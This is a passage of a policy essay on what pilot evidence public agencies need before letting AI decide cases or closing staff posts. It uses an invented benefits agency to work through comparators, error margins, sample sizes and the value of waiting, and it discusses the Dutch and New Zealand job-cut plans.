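# How much pilot evidence should justify replacing public-service staff with AI

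## What a pilot tests, and what changes when the staff leave

Public agencies are trying out AI on work that caseworkers, police call handlers and court staff do today, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit or drafting a ruling on an unpaid invoice. An agency usually begins with a pilot, a trial on real cases that is limited in places, time or volume, before deciding whether to use the system generally. If the results look good, the agency has to decide whether they justify buying the software for every office, letting it send out decisions by itself, or closing the posts of the people who did the work. A pilot can provide ample evidence for buying the software but almost none for closing the posts.

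### Using a tool, letting it act, closing posts

When officials use AI as a tool, they still decide each case, and the agency mainly needs to know whether the tool saves time without making their work worse. The French government tested a conversational assistant for ten months and said in June that it was giving all public-sector workers access. According to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), the assistant cut the time spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%. France has said it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants, so testing the assistant as a tool for them suited the decision it had to make.

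Letting the AI act alone removes the official from individual cases. The evidence for doing so has to come from the AI's own decisions, including its mistakes, because results produced with a person correcting the AI don't show how it performs alone. Closing posts raises the further question of whether the whole service still works without those staff. An agency can let AI decide routine claims and move its caseworkers to appeals, or it can cut staff without giving AI any authority. "Full replacement" means that the AI decides or acts without a person checking each case and that the posts that did the work are closed.

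People usually rely on time savings as a shortcut from one decision to the next. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank set up by the former British prime minister, argued in 2024 that AI could partly automate over 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. That saving would let managers cut a fifth of the workforce only if they could pool the time across many people and nobody filled it with other work. The time each person saves can be small. If an official spends a quarter of an eight-hour day writing, a 12% saving on that work is about 14 minutes.

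Usage figures are even weaker evidence. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a review of a set of government AI projects by the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that AI tools in probation have summarised over 150,000 meetings. This shows that probation staff use the tools, but not how many summaries left out something important, let alone what would happen if no probation officer read them. GDS acknowledges that its teams piloted well but struggled to show value early on, and that moving beyond pilots was slow and took a lot of resources.

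### Levels of authority

"Using AI" can mean anything from having it offer staff a suggestion to having it make the final decision. The table shows four levels of what the AI may do, with examples from a benefit claim, a non-emergency call to the police and a small claim in court.

| Level of authority | Benefit claim | Non-emergency police call | Small claim in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The AI suggests whether the claimant qualifies. A caseworker reads the file and decides. | The AI suggests a priority while a call handler talks to the caller and chooses the response. | The AI summarises the papers and proposes an outcome. A judge decides. |
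| Act after approval | The AI prepares the decision and the letter. Nothing goes out until a caseworker approves it. | The AI takes the call and picks a response, which waits for a handler's approval. | The AI writes the full judgment. A judge signs it or sends it back. |
| Act with sampled checks | The AI sends decisions itself. Caseworkers re-examine a random share of them. | The AI closes or forwards calls. A supervisor listens to a random share. | The AI issues judgments. A judge reviews a random share. |
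| Act alone | A person sees the file only if the claimant challenges the decision. | A person hears the call only if the caller complains. | A judge sees the case only on appeal. |

A person has the last word both when the AI recommends a decision and when it acts after approval, but the caseworker's job is different. A caseworker who gets a recommendation is supposed to form a view of the claim, while one who gets a finished letter is looking for a reason to stop it, and may not look very hard with fifty letters in the queue. The large step comes when the AI acts with only sampled checks or alone, because most cases then reach the public without anyone at the agency having read them. Full replacement is possible only at these last two levels.

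The level also has to fit the case. A police force might reasonably let AI close reports of lost property but still want a handler on any call that mentions a threat.

### An invented agency and some terms

A hypothetical benefits agency has 500 caseworkers who each make 800 decisions a year, or 400,000 in total. They wrongly refuse 4% of claims, which leaves 16,000 people a year without money they should have received. In a 12-week pilot, AI decides 5,000 cases and staff decide another 5,000.

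The staff are the **comparator**, meaning what the agency measures the AI against. The right comparator is usually the existing staff working with their normal caseload and interruptions. A different choice can settle the result in advance, since any AI fails against a perfect caseworker and a mediocre one passes against new recruits in the worst month of the year. The comparison with existing staff also matters to the case for moving quickly. If the AI really did wrongly refuse 3% of claims instead of 4%, every year of waiting would leave another 4,000 people without money they were owed.

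An AI system can make two kinds of error when it classifies a case. If "positive" means that the claimant qualifies, a **false positive** is an award to someone who does not qualify, and a **false negative** is a refusal of someone who does. These meanings depend on what the system is looking for. In fraud detection, "positive" means suspected fraud, so a false positive is an honest claimant under investigation. On the police line, a false negative might be an urgent call that the AI treats as routine.

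The 4% counts only one kind of error, wrongful refusals. An AI that approved every claim would make none of these errors, but it would be useless. A single "accuracy" figure has a different problem, because it counts a refusal that leaves a family without rent money the same as an overpayment the agency might later recover.

A pilot sees only some of the cases, so its results depend partly on chance. Suppose caseworkers in the pilot wrongly refuse 200 of their 5,000 claims, or 4%. The 95% **confidence interval** runs from about 3.5% to 4.5%. If the same pilot were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Across 400,000 decisions a year, that range amounts to between roughly 14,000 and 18,000 wrongful refusals.

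The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, not for differences between the pilot offices and other offices. If the pilot offices serve mostly young claimants with online payslips, the AI's error rate there may be measured quite precisely and still be a poor guide to its error rate in an office full of self-employed fishermen with paper accounts. A larger pilot in the same offices does little to show whether the result holds in other places, at other times, or for other kinds of claimant.

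### What leaves with the staff

A caseworker who makes 800 decisions a year makes about 185 in twelve weeks, so the 5,000 cases given to the AI were the work of about 27 people. The other 473 posts remained. The pilot therefore tested an agency with about 5% of its casework automated and experienced staff still available to answer a confused claimant's call or notice that a form had changed. Their help may explain some of the AI's good result.

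Closing posts is harder to undo than switching on software because the agency loses what its staff take with them, most obviously their skill. If the agency closes 450 of its 500 posts and then finds a serious fault in the AI, the 50 remaining caseworkers can decide only 40,000 claims a year. The other 360,000 pile up at 30,000 a month while the agency recruits and trains replacements, with few people left who know the job.

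Local knowledge is harder to measure. A caseworker may know that one large employer always dates its payslips a month late, or that a certain hostel's residents never receive their post. Nobody wrote this down, because there was always someone to ask. Losing this knowledge may not affect the error rate for some time, and the first errors will be among people with unusual circumstances.

Replacing the staff also removes the agency's basis for comparison. The 4% is the share of claims that staff wrongly refused in a particular period. If the AI wrongly refuses 5% two years later, it may have got worse, or the claims may have got harder and caseworkers would now wrongly refuse 6%. The agency cannot tell which without staff deciding similar claims.

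Closing posts can still be justified. Payroll savings come from cutting posts, and an agency that pays indefinitely for both the AI and all 500 caseworkers is spending money that could go to claimants. But the decision to close posts needs its own evidence, and two governments have recently given figures for job cuts without waiting for much of it.

### The Dutch and New Zealand plans

On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the Dutch state secretary in charge of government reform, sent parliament a progress letter promising a simpler, smarter and smaller government (*Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid*, 2026). EconoTimes reported an estimated reduction of about 25,000 of 160,016 full-time posts, or 15.6% (*Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs*, 2026). The savings target rises from €901 million in 2027 to €3.49 billion in 2035. Police and defence are exempt. Many organisations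 face cuts of roughly 20%, a few face about 45%, and one could lose 60%, partly because temporary budgets are running out.

It is unclear how much of the plan depends on AI. Headlines called it AI-led, and *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that parliament has passed non-binding motions asking for a 20% productivity gain through AI. The cabinet wants chatbots and other AI to take over administrative tasks and contact with the public on a large scale (Monterie, 2026, *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel*). Yet the government has not attributed any specific number of job cuts to AI. According to EconoTimes, a general efficiency gain, capped at 0.5% a year, would supply about a third of the savings, and the rest requires choices about changing or ending public functions. Much of the plan is therefore a decision to do less, and no AI pilot could show whether that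 decision is right.

For the part that does rest on AI, the Dutch government committed to cutting staff before setting out what AI would contribute. The *Actieagenda Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), a letter from June, committed the cabinet to a smaller civil service and aimed to cut overhead posts in the core ministries from 50% of staffing towards 35%, with the help of AI where possible. The same letter listed the use of AI for repetitive administrative work as something still to investigate. The estimate of 25,000 followed in October, and the goals and savings proposals for AI are due in the first quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' account of the October letter mentions no trial in which AI did the work of the posts in question.

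*Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reports that Vlam, a Dutch AI chat tool for civil servants, was expected to be rolled out broadly in the second half of 2026. Even an excellent trial of Vlam would show the cabinet only how officials work with a chat tool, not whether an agency can manage with a fifth fewer officials.

Some of the best reasons for doubt come from the government itself. Its review found that earlier digitisation and automation did not reduce staff and costs as expected, because new responsibilities, extra capacity needs and contractors absorbed some of the gains. Van der Burg has warned that AI is no cure-all and told van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, that government has to invest before it can save. EenVandaag noted in *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) that every cabinet since Ruud Lubbers took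 office in 1982 has wanted to cut the civil service. Central-government staffing still grew by 41% between 2018 and 2025.

Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, described a newer problem to The Straits Times. AI can reduce the number of people a government needs, but citizens can also use AI to bombard the government with complaints. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his co-authors have documented 84 such AI-assisted surges in 11 countries. A pilot with a fixed 5,000 cases cannot measure a rise in the number of cases.

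Parliament debated the plan in early December. Mohammed Mohandis, an MP for the party PRO, asked what the government would stop doing if it had fewer officials, as Dagblad010 reported in *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026). He was open to using AI to lighten officials' workload, as long as people could still contact their government.

New Zealand's government plans to cut 8,700 public-service posts. The public case against the plan comes from the Public Service Association, the country's largest trade union, which has an interest in the outcome. In the union's June statement, *Government Cuts* (2026), national secretary Fleur Fitzsimons accused ministers of sacking workers and "hoping AI fills the gap", days after parliament had passed a law allowing automated welfare decisions. She said that no country has evidence that AI can replace public-sector workers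 on this scale, and that the government was cutting the IT teams that would have to help other staff use the technology.

The union opposes the cuts and had no reason to look for trials that might support them, so its statement does not settle what evidence ministers had. The statement mentions no New Zealand pilot. Its broader claim is harder to dismiss as self-interested, because GDS, whose job is to get AI into public services, also had difficulty showing the value of its pilots early on. This does not show that AI cannot do the work of the 8,700, but it does mean that ministers who say it can should be able to name the trial, the offices and the error rates.

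## Setting the standard and the required certainty before the pilot

An agency that sees the results before it chooses a standard can nearly always find one that the AI meets. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 4.6% of claims and caseworkers wrongly refuse 4%. A manager who wants to replace the caseworkers can say that the gap is small, that the caseworkers in the trial were unusually good, or that the AI was much faster. All of this may be true, but nobody can tell whether the same manager would also have accepted 5.5%.

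The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) advises agencies to adopt "no-go criteria", findings that would lead them to drop a system, and to keep reconsidering their choice of AI during development. An agency deciding whether to replace staff has to settle whom the AI must match, how much worse it may be and still pass, and how sure the agency must be before it closes posts.

### Whom the AI has to match

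The invented benefits agency could compare its AI with several groups of caseworkers. Its 500 caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of claims on average. Suppose its 50 best wrongly refuse 2%, and ordinary caseworkers who use the AI as an adviser wrongly refuse 3%. If the AI wrongly refuses 3.5% when it decides alone, it does better than the average caseworker but worse than the other two groups.

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) argues that the standard should be average staff. Volokh, an American law professor, proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks. A panel of experts grades the work without knowing which of it came from the program, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer.

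For an AI judge, the panel might be retired judges, and the measure would be how often an opinion persuades them that its result is right. Volokh chose persuasion because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct. The AI could begin by drafting opinions for a judge. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts and it also passed the contest, it could decide cases itself, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking every brief.

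"Average" here means the average of the people the AI would replace. Volokh would measure a candidate for the Supreme Court against experienced appellate judges, not ordinary trial judges. By the same reasoning, if a specialist team handles claims from the self-employed, the AI has to match that team on those claims. The best staff are the right comparator only if the agency could fill the whole service with people like them.

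The contest needs some changes before an agency can use it. Ten tasks are far too few to detect rare errors. An AI that wrongly refuses 8% of claims, twice the staff rate, has a 43% chance of making no wrongful refusals in ten random claims. Volokh offers ten only as an illustration, so an agency can easily use more.

Using persuasion as the test is a bigger problem, because most benefit claims depend on facts. A refusal letter can be convincing even when it relies on a payslip that the AI misread. For fact-finding, Volokh proposes a different test, which uses recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers already know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. A benefits agency could do this with old claims whose facts a later investigation established. Volokh admits that such cases aren't fully representative, since in many disputes nobody ever learns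 the truth.

Promoting an AI also differs from promoting a person in the scale of the possible harm. A careless new partner harms their own clients, while a promoted AI may decide every claim in the country. A contest that measures average quality does not reveal a fault that affects thousands of people on the same day.

An agency that can buy AI to decide claims can usually buy it to advise caseworkers too, so the alternative to replacement is often the existing staff with the tool. CDT wants evidence of a system's strengths over other solutions. In American courts, judges who work without AI may be disappearing as a point of comparison anyway. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, mentions surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI tools in some capacity.

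The pilot should include a third group, caseworkers who use the AI as an adviser, so that the agency tests whether people and AI do better together instead of assuming it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) consider that assumption far too optimistic for decisions about people, and they are just as critical of the claim that machines will improve on awful human decision-makers.

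The law sets a minimum standard that applies whichever group the agency chooses. If claimants have a legal right to a decision within six weeks and staff miss that deadline in a third of cases, an AI that misses it equally often is no worse than staff, but the agency is still breaking the law. The legal standard for accuracy is less clear. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads the US Supreme Court's decisions on fair procedure as requiring a process that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases, not a correct result in each one. On that reading, the law largely leaves the agency to choose and defend an acceptable error rate.

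### Whether the work suits a machine

Some work isn't ready for a comparison between staff and AI. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on human "algorithms" that suffer from fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, so the useful question is whether human or machine algorithms work better. They still want officials to decide case by case, and only after checking some preconditions. According to a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's law school, *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, the main ones are that the agency can define the objective precisely, the task recurs often enough to produce plenty of data, and data collection and retraining keep up with changes in the world.

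If the work qualifies, the agency should test how well the AI meets the objective and how it affects both the people whose cases it handles and the wider public. Coglianese and Lai consider a formal cost-benefit analysis and the balancing test that American courts use to decide whether a procedure is fair, but they prefer a checklist of criteria for judging both the staff and the AI.

The preconditions best fit systems that learn from an agency's own past decisions. A modern language model can read a benefit claim without such training, so an agency with few past cases can still use AI, but it needs enough cases to test whether the AI works. If a rare type of claim arrives 60 times a year, a 12-week pilot will include only about 14 of them. The agency also now needs a precise objective for testing rather than for training, because it can't count wrongful refusals without first defining what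 makes a refusal wrongful.

Coglianese and Lai's checklist, however, calls for "demonstrable improvements over the status quo" without specifying how large or how certain those improvements must be. A checklist also lets officials decide after the pilot that speed mattered more than accuracy. The agency can prevent this by writing down beforehand which criteria the AI must meet and which can be traded off against each other.

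Huq asks whether people affected by a decision have a right to have a human make it. He considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to treat people as individuals, and effects on society, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. On tasks that either humans or machines could do, he thinks machines will often make fewer errors of both kinds. One study he cites suggests that machine-led decisions on whom to release in domestic-violence cases could have cut repeat offending from 20% to 10%, although other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by a particular person.

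Huq would not use machines for decisions that have too little data, have no measurable outcome to predict, or require an ethical judgement. Elsewhere he suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than to a human one. This puts the quality of the decision ahead of who makes it, which is the priority a pilot needs. But his general view of machines is not evidence about a particular system, and he writes that many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed.

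Huq's last limit can still apply to a pilot, even though today's language models can write fluently about ethical questions, because there may be no agreed answers to mark them against. For example, if caseworkers may accept late claims in cases of hardship, the agency has to define a good use of that discretion before it can test an AI on it. If it can't define this, it should leave those claims with people.

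An agency's standard should count both the errors the AI makes and the errors that remain after correction. In one of Huq's examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and the authorities denied her federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 16,000 people a year and correct half of these cases within a month, which leaves 8,000. If an AI wrongly refuses only 12,000 people but the agency now catches only a quarter of the mistakes, 9,000 remain.

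### How much worse is still acceptable

No pilot can prove that an AI is exactly as good as staff, because chance always leaves some doubt. The agency therefore has to set a **non-inferiority margin**, the largest drop in performance it would still count as "no worse than staff". The AI passes only if the confidence interval for the difference between AI and staff performance excludes any drop larger than the margin.

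An AI can match staff in the pilot and still not pass this test. Suppose staff and AI each decide 5,000 claims and wrongly refuse 200 of them. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse. If the agency has set a margin of half a point, the AI does not pass, because it could be 0.8 points worse than staff, which would mean wrongly refusing roughly 3,000 more people a year.

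Agencies can easily make the mistake of treating "no statistically significant difference" as a pass. This favors small pilots, since a trial with 50 claims on each side will hardly ever find a significant difference when errors are rare. If the agency must instead show that any worsening is smaller than a set margin, it has to collect enough cases to rule out a larger one.

To choose the margin for wrongful refusals, the agency can work out how many people it would affect and weigh that against what the public gains. A margin of half a percentage point on 400,000 claims a year would allow 2,000 more wrongful refusals. If closing 450 posts saves £20m a year, the agency would be accepting one more wrongful refusal for every £10,000 saved. Some ministers might defend that trade, particularly if claimants also got their money weeks earlier and the agency spent part of the savings on finding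 its mistakes. If the AI saves neither money nor time, the agency has no reason to accept any increase in wrongful refusals.

The margin should always be measured from the original staff rate. If each new version of the AI only has to come within half a percentage point of the version before it, four upgrades could take wrongful refusals from 4% to 6% without any version failing.

For police stops, a margin on the error rate alone can badly mislead. Suppose officers stop 1,000 people a month and find nothing on 700 of them. With an AI choosing whom to stop, they stop 3,000 a month and find nothing on 2,040. The share of fruitless stops falls from 70% to 68%, but the number almost triples. The force needs a limit on the number of fruitless stops as well as on the rate.

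A fixed limit matters for money too. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented example of an organisation that expands a pilot. One in a hundred attempted actions is unsafe, each one that isn't stopped costs $200, and the organisation will tolerate losses of up to $300,000 a year. Without any checks, the expected annual loss is $219,000 at the pilot's 300 cases a day, but $1.2 million at the planned 1,644. To stay within the limit after expanding, the organisation would have to stop about 75% of the unsafe actions, but its 600 daily human reviews would stop only 31%.

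The margin for wrongful detention should be zero or less, because time spent in a cell can't be given back. Even with a margin of zero, the confidence interval has to rule out any worsening, so the pilot must show that the AI wrongly detains fewer people than the current process. The agency also has to set a margin for the opposite error, the release of someone who goes on to hurt a victim. Otherwise an AI could pass by releasing everyone. How to weigh the two errors is a political and legal choice that the people running the pilot shouldn't make alone.

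### Errors that the average hides

An AI can match the staff's average error rate and still do more harm to one group of claimants. Suppose 10% of claimants, or 40,000 a year, are self-employed, and staff wrongly refuse 4% of claims both from them and from everyone else. If the AI wrongly refuses 13% of claims from the self-employed and 3% of the rest, its overall rate is also 4%, but wrongful refusals among the self-employed rise from 1,600 to 5,200 a year.

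The agency therefore needs a margin for each group it has reason to worry about, and must choose the measure in advance. Huq points to research on bail algorithms which found that the usual measures of error can't all be equal across groups at once. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claimants qualify in one group and 500 of 1,000 qualify in another. In both groups, the AI wrongly refuses 4% of those who qualify and correctly refuses 90% of those who don't.

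People who qualify face the same risk of being wrongly refused in both groups. But in the first group the AI refuses 126 people, 36 of whom qualified, so 29% of its refusals are wrong. In the second it refuses 470 people, 20 of whom qualified, so about 4% are wrong. An official who wants equal risk for people who qualify will call this AI fair, but one who wants refusals to be equally reliable in both groups will not. Huq adds that returning to human decisions doesn't solve this, since people can distribute their errors just as unfairly and make more of them.

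Many errors can also come from a single fault. Five hundred caseworkers who wrongly refuse 16,000 people a year make about 32 such mistakes each, for many different reasons. An AI might make all 16,000 by misreading the payslips of people paid every four weeks. If caseworkers' errors were purely random, a wrongly refused claimant who applied again and saw someone else would have a 96% chance of avoiding a second wrongful refusal. If all 16,000 reapplied, staff would wrongly refuse only 640 of them again, whereas the AI would refuse them all.

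Real caseworkers share training and guidance, so some of their mistakes repeat too. A repeated fault has one advantage, because once somebody spots it, the agency can correct it everywhere and search its records for everyone affected. The standard could limit the share of errors that come from any one cause and require a person or a different system to reconsider refusals.

### What waiting is worth

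Even an AI that looks better than staff may not justify closing posts yet. Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which deals with developing natural areas that nobody could restore afterwards. A planner who only compares building now with never building overlooks the option of waiting, learning more and then choosing. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step **quasi-option value**. The OECD notes that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn all being present.

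Over five years, closing the benefits agency's 450 posts would save £100m if the AI is sound and cost the agency £150m if it isn't, for instance in compensation, temporary staff and rebuilding the service. A further year of trial costs £5m and gives up £20m of savings if the AI is sound. We assume for now that the trial shows correctly whether the AI is sound.

If there is a 20% chance that the AI is unsound, acting now is worth 0.8 × £100m minus 0.2 × £150m, or £50m. If the agency waits, it pays £5m for the trial, then has an 80% chance of saving £80m and a 20% chance of dropping the AI. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × £80m minus £5m, or £59m.

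The £9m advantage is the expected loss of £30m that the trial lets the agency avoid (20% of £150m), minus the trial's £5m cost and £16m in expected savings forgone. As the chance of failure falls, the expected loss avoided shrinks and the expected savings forgone grow. If *p* is the chance of failure, acting now is worth 100 − 250*p* and waiting is worth 75 − 80*p*, in millions of pounds. The two are equal when *p* is about 15%.

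A manager who only compared replacing staff now with never replacing them would go ahead at any chance of failure below 40%. Allowing for the option to wait lowers that threshold to 15%. To use this result, the agency only needs to judge whether the chance of failure is above or below 15%, and to write down its reasons before the pilot.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that taking an irreversible step can still be better than waiting if its immediate benefits are large enough. The threshold also depends heavily on how irreversible the step is. If the agency kept enough experienced staff to limit the loss from an unsound AI to £50m, acting now would be better than waiting as long as the chance of failure was below 36%. The agency would have to subtract the cost of keeping those staff from the savings.

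Health services make this kind of decision regularly. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, describe four possible decisions about a new treatment: approve it, approve it while research continues, allow it only within research, or reject it. They first ask whether the treatment is expected to be good value for money, then whether approval would commit money that nobody can recover, whether more research is worth its cost, and whether that research could still happen after approval.

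Buying AI and closing posts differ on those last points. An agency that gives caseworkers an AI adviser can keep studying it and can cancel the contract, so approval with research makes sense. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers has spent money it can't recover and lost the people it would need for a fair comparison. Claxton and colleagues conclude that in such circumstances it can be right to allow a technology only within research, even when its expected value is positive. An earlier report on NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, adds that large irrecoverable costs can even justify rejection (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012, *Informing a decision framework*).

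*Assessment of medical device features in health technology assessment*, a review of NICE's guidance on medical technologies, found that NICE called for more research, such as randomised trials, in 86% of the cases where it didn't recommend routine use. A minister considering a promising but unproven AI could likewise call for more research instead of approving or rejecting it.

### When the trial can be wrong

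Real trials are less reliable. Suppose a year's trial passes a sound AI 90% of the time and fails an unsound one 80% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that the AI is unsound, there is a 72% chance that it is sound and passes, yielding £80m, and a 4% chance that it is unsound but passes anyway, losing £150m. Waiting is then worth an average of £46.6m after the cost of the trial, which is less than the £50m from acting now.

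| Chance that the AI is unsound | Act now | Wait for a perfect trial | Wait for the imperfect trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £87.5m | £71m | £61.9m |
| 10% | £75m | £67m | £56.8m |
| 15% | £62.5m | £63m | £51.7m |
| 20% | £50m | £59m | £46.6m |
| 30% | £25m | £51m | £36.4m |
| 40% | £0 | £43m | £26.2m |

The imperfect trial is worth waiting for only if the chance of failure is above 22%, which is a good argument against weak pilots. A trial so poor that it passed every AI would leave the agency £21m worse off than if it had acted at once, because the agency would pay for the trial and wait for the results without learning anything. Srivastava recommends treating the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a pilot could be worth, then estimating how much the particular experiment can teach. In this example, the upper limit is £30m, but the information from the imperfect trial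 is worth only about £16m.

Much of the loss in these figures comes from wrongly failing a sound AI, because they assume that the agency then gives up for good. If it instead ran a second year's trial that settled the matter, waiting would be worth £50.2m, almost the same as acting now. With numbers that close, the decision depends on things the agency can only guess at, such as the size of the loss from an unsound AI, and it would do better to improve the trial than to argue over small differences in the estimates.

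Fisher and Hanemann write that the case for some development becomes stronger if only development can produce the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells offshore to find out how much oil is there. Fisher and Hanemann add that development is often not the only source of information, and that it matters how much development the learning requires. An agency can learn how an AI decides ordinary claims by running it in shadow mode, in which the AI decides real claims but only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. To learn how claimants react to a refusal from a machine, the agency has to send some refusals, but it can run both tests without closing 450 posts.

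### The case for moving sooner

The figures so far cover only the agency's money, not the effect on people who are waiting. While the trial runs, they have to rely on the existing service, which may be bad. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay by Coglianese and Lai in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of the US tax service, which estimated in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process. It was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to clear the backlog.

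Error rates make slow services look better than they are. A claimant who waits four months for a correct award goes without money for as long as one who is wrongly refused and then paid four months later, but only the refusal counts as an error. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat describes waiting months for a hearing over a traffic ticket and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He suggests that courts try AI in minor cases if everyone involved agrees.

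Human decisions can also be less consistent than an average suggests. If two caseworkers independently read the same files and disagree on 10% of them, and each file has only one right answer, at least 5% of their decisions must be wrong. For the claimants in those files, the result depends on which caseworker happens to get the file. Volokh notes that judges may favour people who are attractive or charismatic, or lawyers who gave money to their election campaigns. An AI may also be prejudiced, but an agency can test it for prejudice on thousands of altered files, which it can't do with a caseworker.

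Keeping people in charge can be the riskier choice. Huq recalls that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which found them far less often.

*An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* describes how, when medical evidence is insufficient, the US Preventive Services Task Force presents the harm of doing nothing alongside the harm of the treatment and the cost of withdrawing it if it fails. According to *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, NICE has become increasingly generous about what counts as enough evidence, which gives patients faster access to new medicines but leaves less confidence about their effects.

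Counting the benefit to claimants can change the answer for the invented agency. Suppose faster decisions from a sound AI are worth £100 per claim to claimants, or £40m a year. Waiting a year then means forgoing three times as much benefit, and acting at once is better than waiting for a perfect trial if the chance of failure is below 31%, rather than 15%. The calculation should also include the harm an unsound AI does to claimants. If that harm came to £100m on top of the agency's own losses, the threshold would fall to 21%.

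The argument from delay is strong, but most of it concerns how soon the AI starts deciding claims, not how soon the caseworkers leave. The agency could let the AI work through the backlog and send out awards, accepting some overpayments, while caseworkers review every claim it would refuse. Claimants would get their money sooner, and the agency would learn how the AI performs on live cases. The agency would go without £20m a year in payroll savings until it knew more, but it could cut the jobs once the evidence was good enough. If it cut them too early, it couldn't quickly rehire people who know the job.

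## How many cases are enough

In the hypothetical agency's pilot, the AI handles 5,000 claims and staff handle another 5,000. Those are enough cases to compare roughly how often each makes a common error, but far too few to rule out a rare disaster. Before the pilot starts, the agency should use simple arithmetic to work out which questions the pilot can answer, since twelve weeks may be too short to settle the one it cares about most.

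### Common errors

Suppose the AI and staff have the same true rate *p* of wrongly refusing claims. If each decides *n* claims, their observed rates will still differ by chance. The **standard error**, the usual size of such a difference, is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. If *p* is 4% and each side decides 5,000 claims, the standard error is 0.39 percentage points.

The agency then picks two risks. One is the risk of passing an AI that is worse than staff by the full non-inferiority margin. To hold this at 5%, the agency passes the AI only if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin (call this number *z*₁). The other is the risk of failing an AI that is as good as staff. Holding that at 20%, which statisticians call 80% **power**, takes another 0.842 standard errors (*z*₂). The margin therefore has to be *z*₁ + *z*₂ standard errors wide, and rearranging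 gives the number of cases:

cases on each side = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

For the agency, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is 6.18 and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0768, which multiply to 0.475. Dividing by 0.01², for a margin of one percentage point, gives about 4,750 claims on each side. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 19,000. The planned pilot is big enough for a one-point margin, which would allow 4,000 more wrongful refusals a year, but not for the half-point margin discussed earlier.

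If the AI is actually better than staff, its advantage adds to the margin, so the pilot can be smaller. The table shows how many claims are needed on each side at the same two risks, when staff wrongly refuse 4%.

| Margin | AI wrongly refuses 4% | AI wrongly refuses 3.5% | AI wrongly refuses 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,750 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Half a point | 19,000 | 4,500 | 1,900 |
| A quarter of a point | 76,000 | 7,900 | 2,700 |
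| Zero | No number is enough | 17,900 | 4,200 |

This is a good argument against demanding very large trials for everything. If the AI cuts wrongful refusals from 4% to 3%, the planned pilot is large enough to show it, even with a margin of zero. But the agency shouldn't plan on 3% just because the vendor promises it. If the true figure is 3.5%, a pilot with 4,200 claims in each group will probably fail to meet a zero margin.

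The agency also chooses how much of each of the two risks to accept. A 20% chance of failing a sound AI is high when delay is expensive. If the agency cuts that risk to 10% and uses the stricter 95% confidence interval from the previous section, it needs about 8,100 claims a side for a one-point margin, instead of 4,750.

After the claims are decided, someone has to establish which refusals were wrong. If a quarter of 38,000 claims are refused and a careful re-examination takes two hours, the agency needs 19,000 hours of experienced staff time, or roughly eleven or twelve people for a year. It can save some of this time by giving the AI and the caseworkers the same claims. If half of each side's errors are on the same claims, about 2,500 shared claims can replace 9,500 separate ones. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) mentions another saving,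 which is to collect data on participants before the trial and use it to make the estimates more precise.

### Harms too rare to show up

Some harms are so grave that the agency hopes to see none. An AI on a police line might close a call from someone in danger, or a benefits AI might stop payments to a claimant who then loses her home. Even if a pilot records no such cases, the true rate may be above zero.

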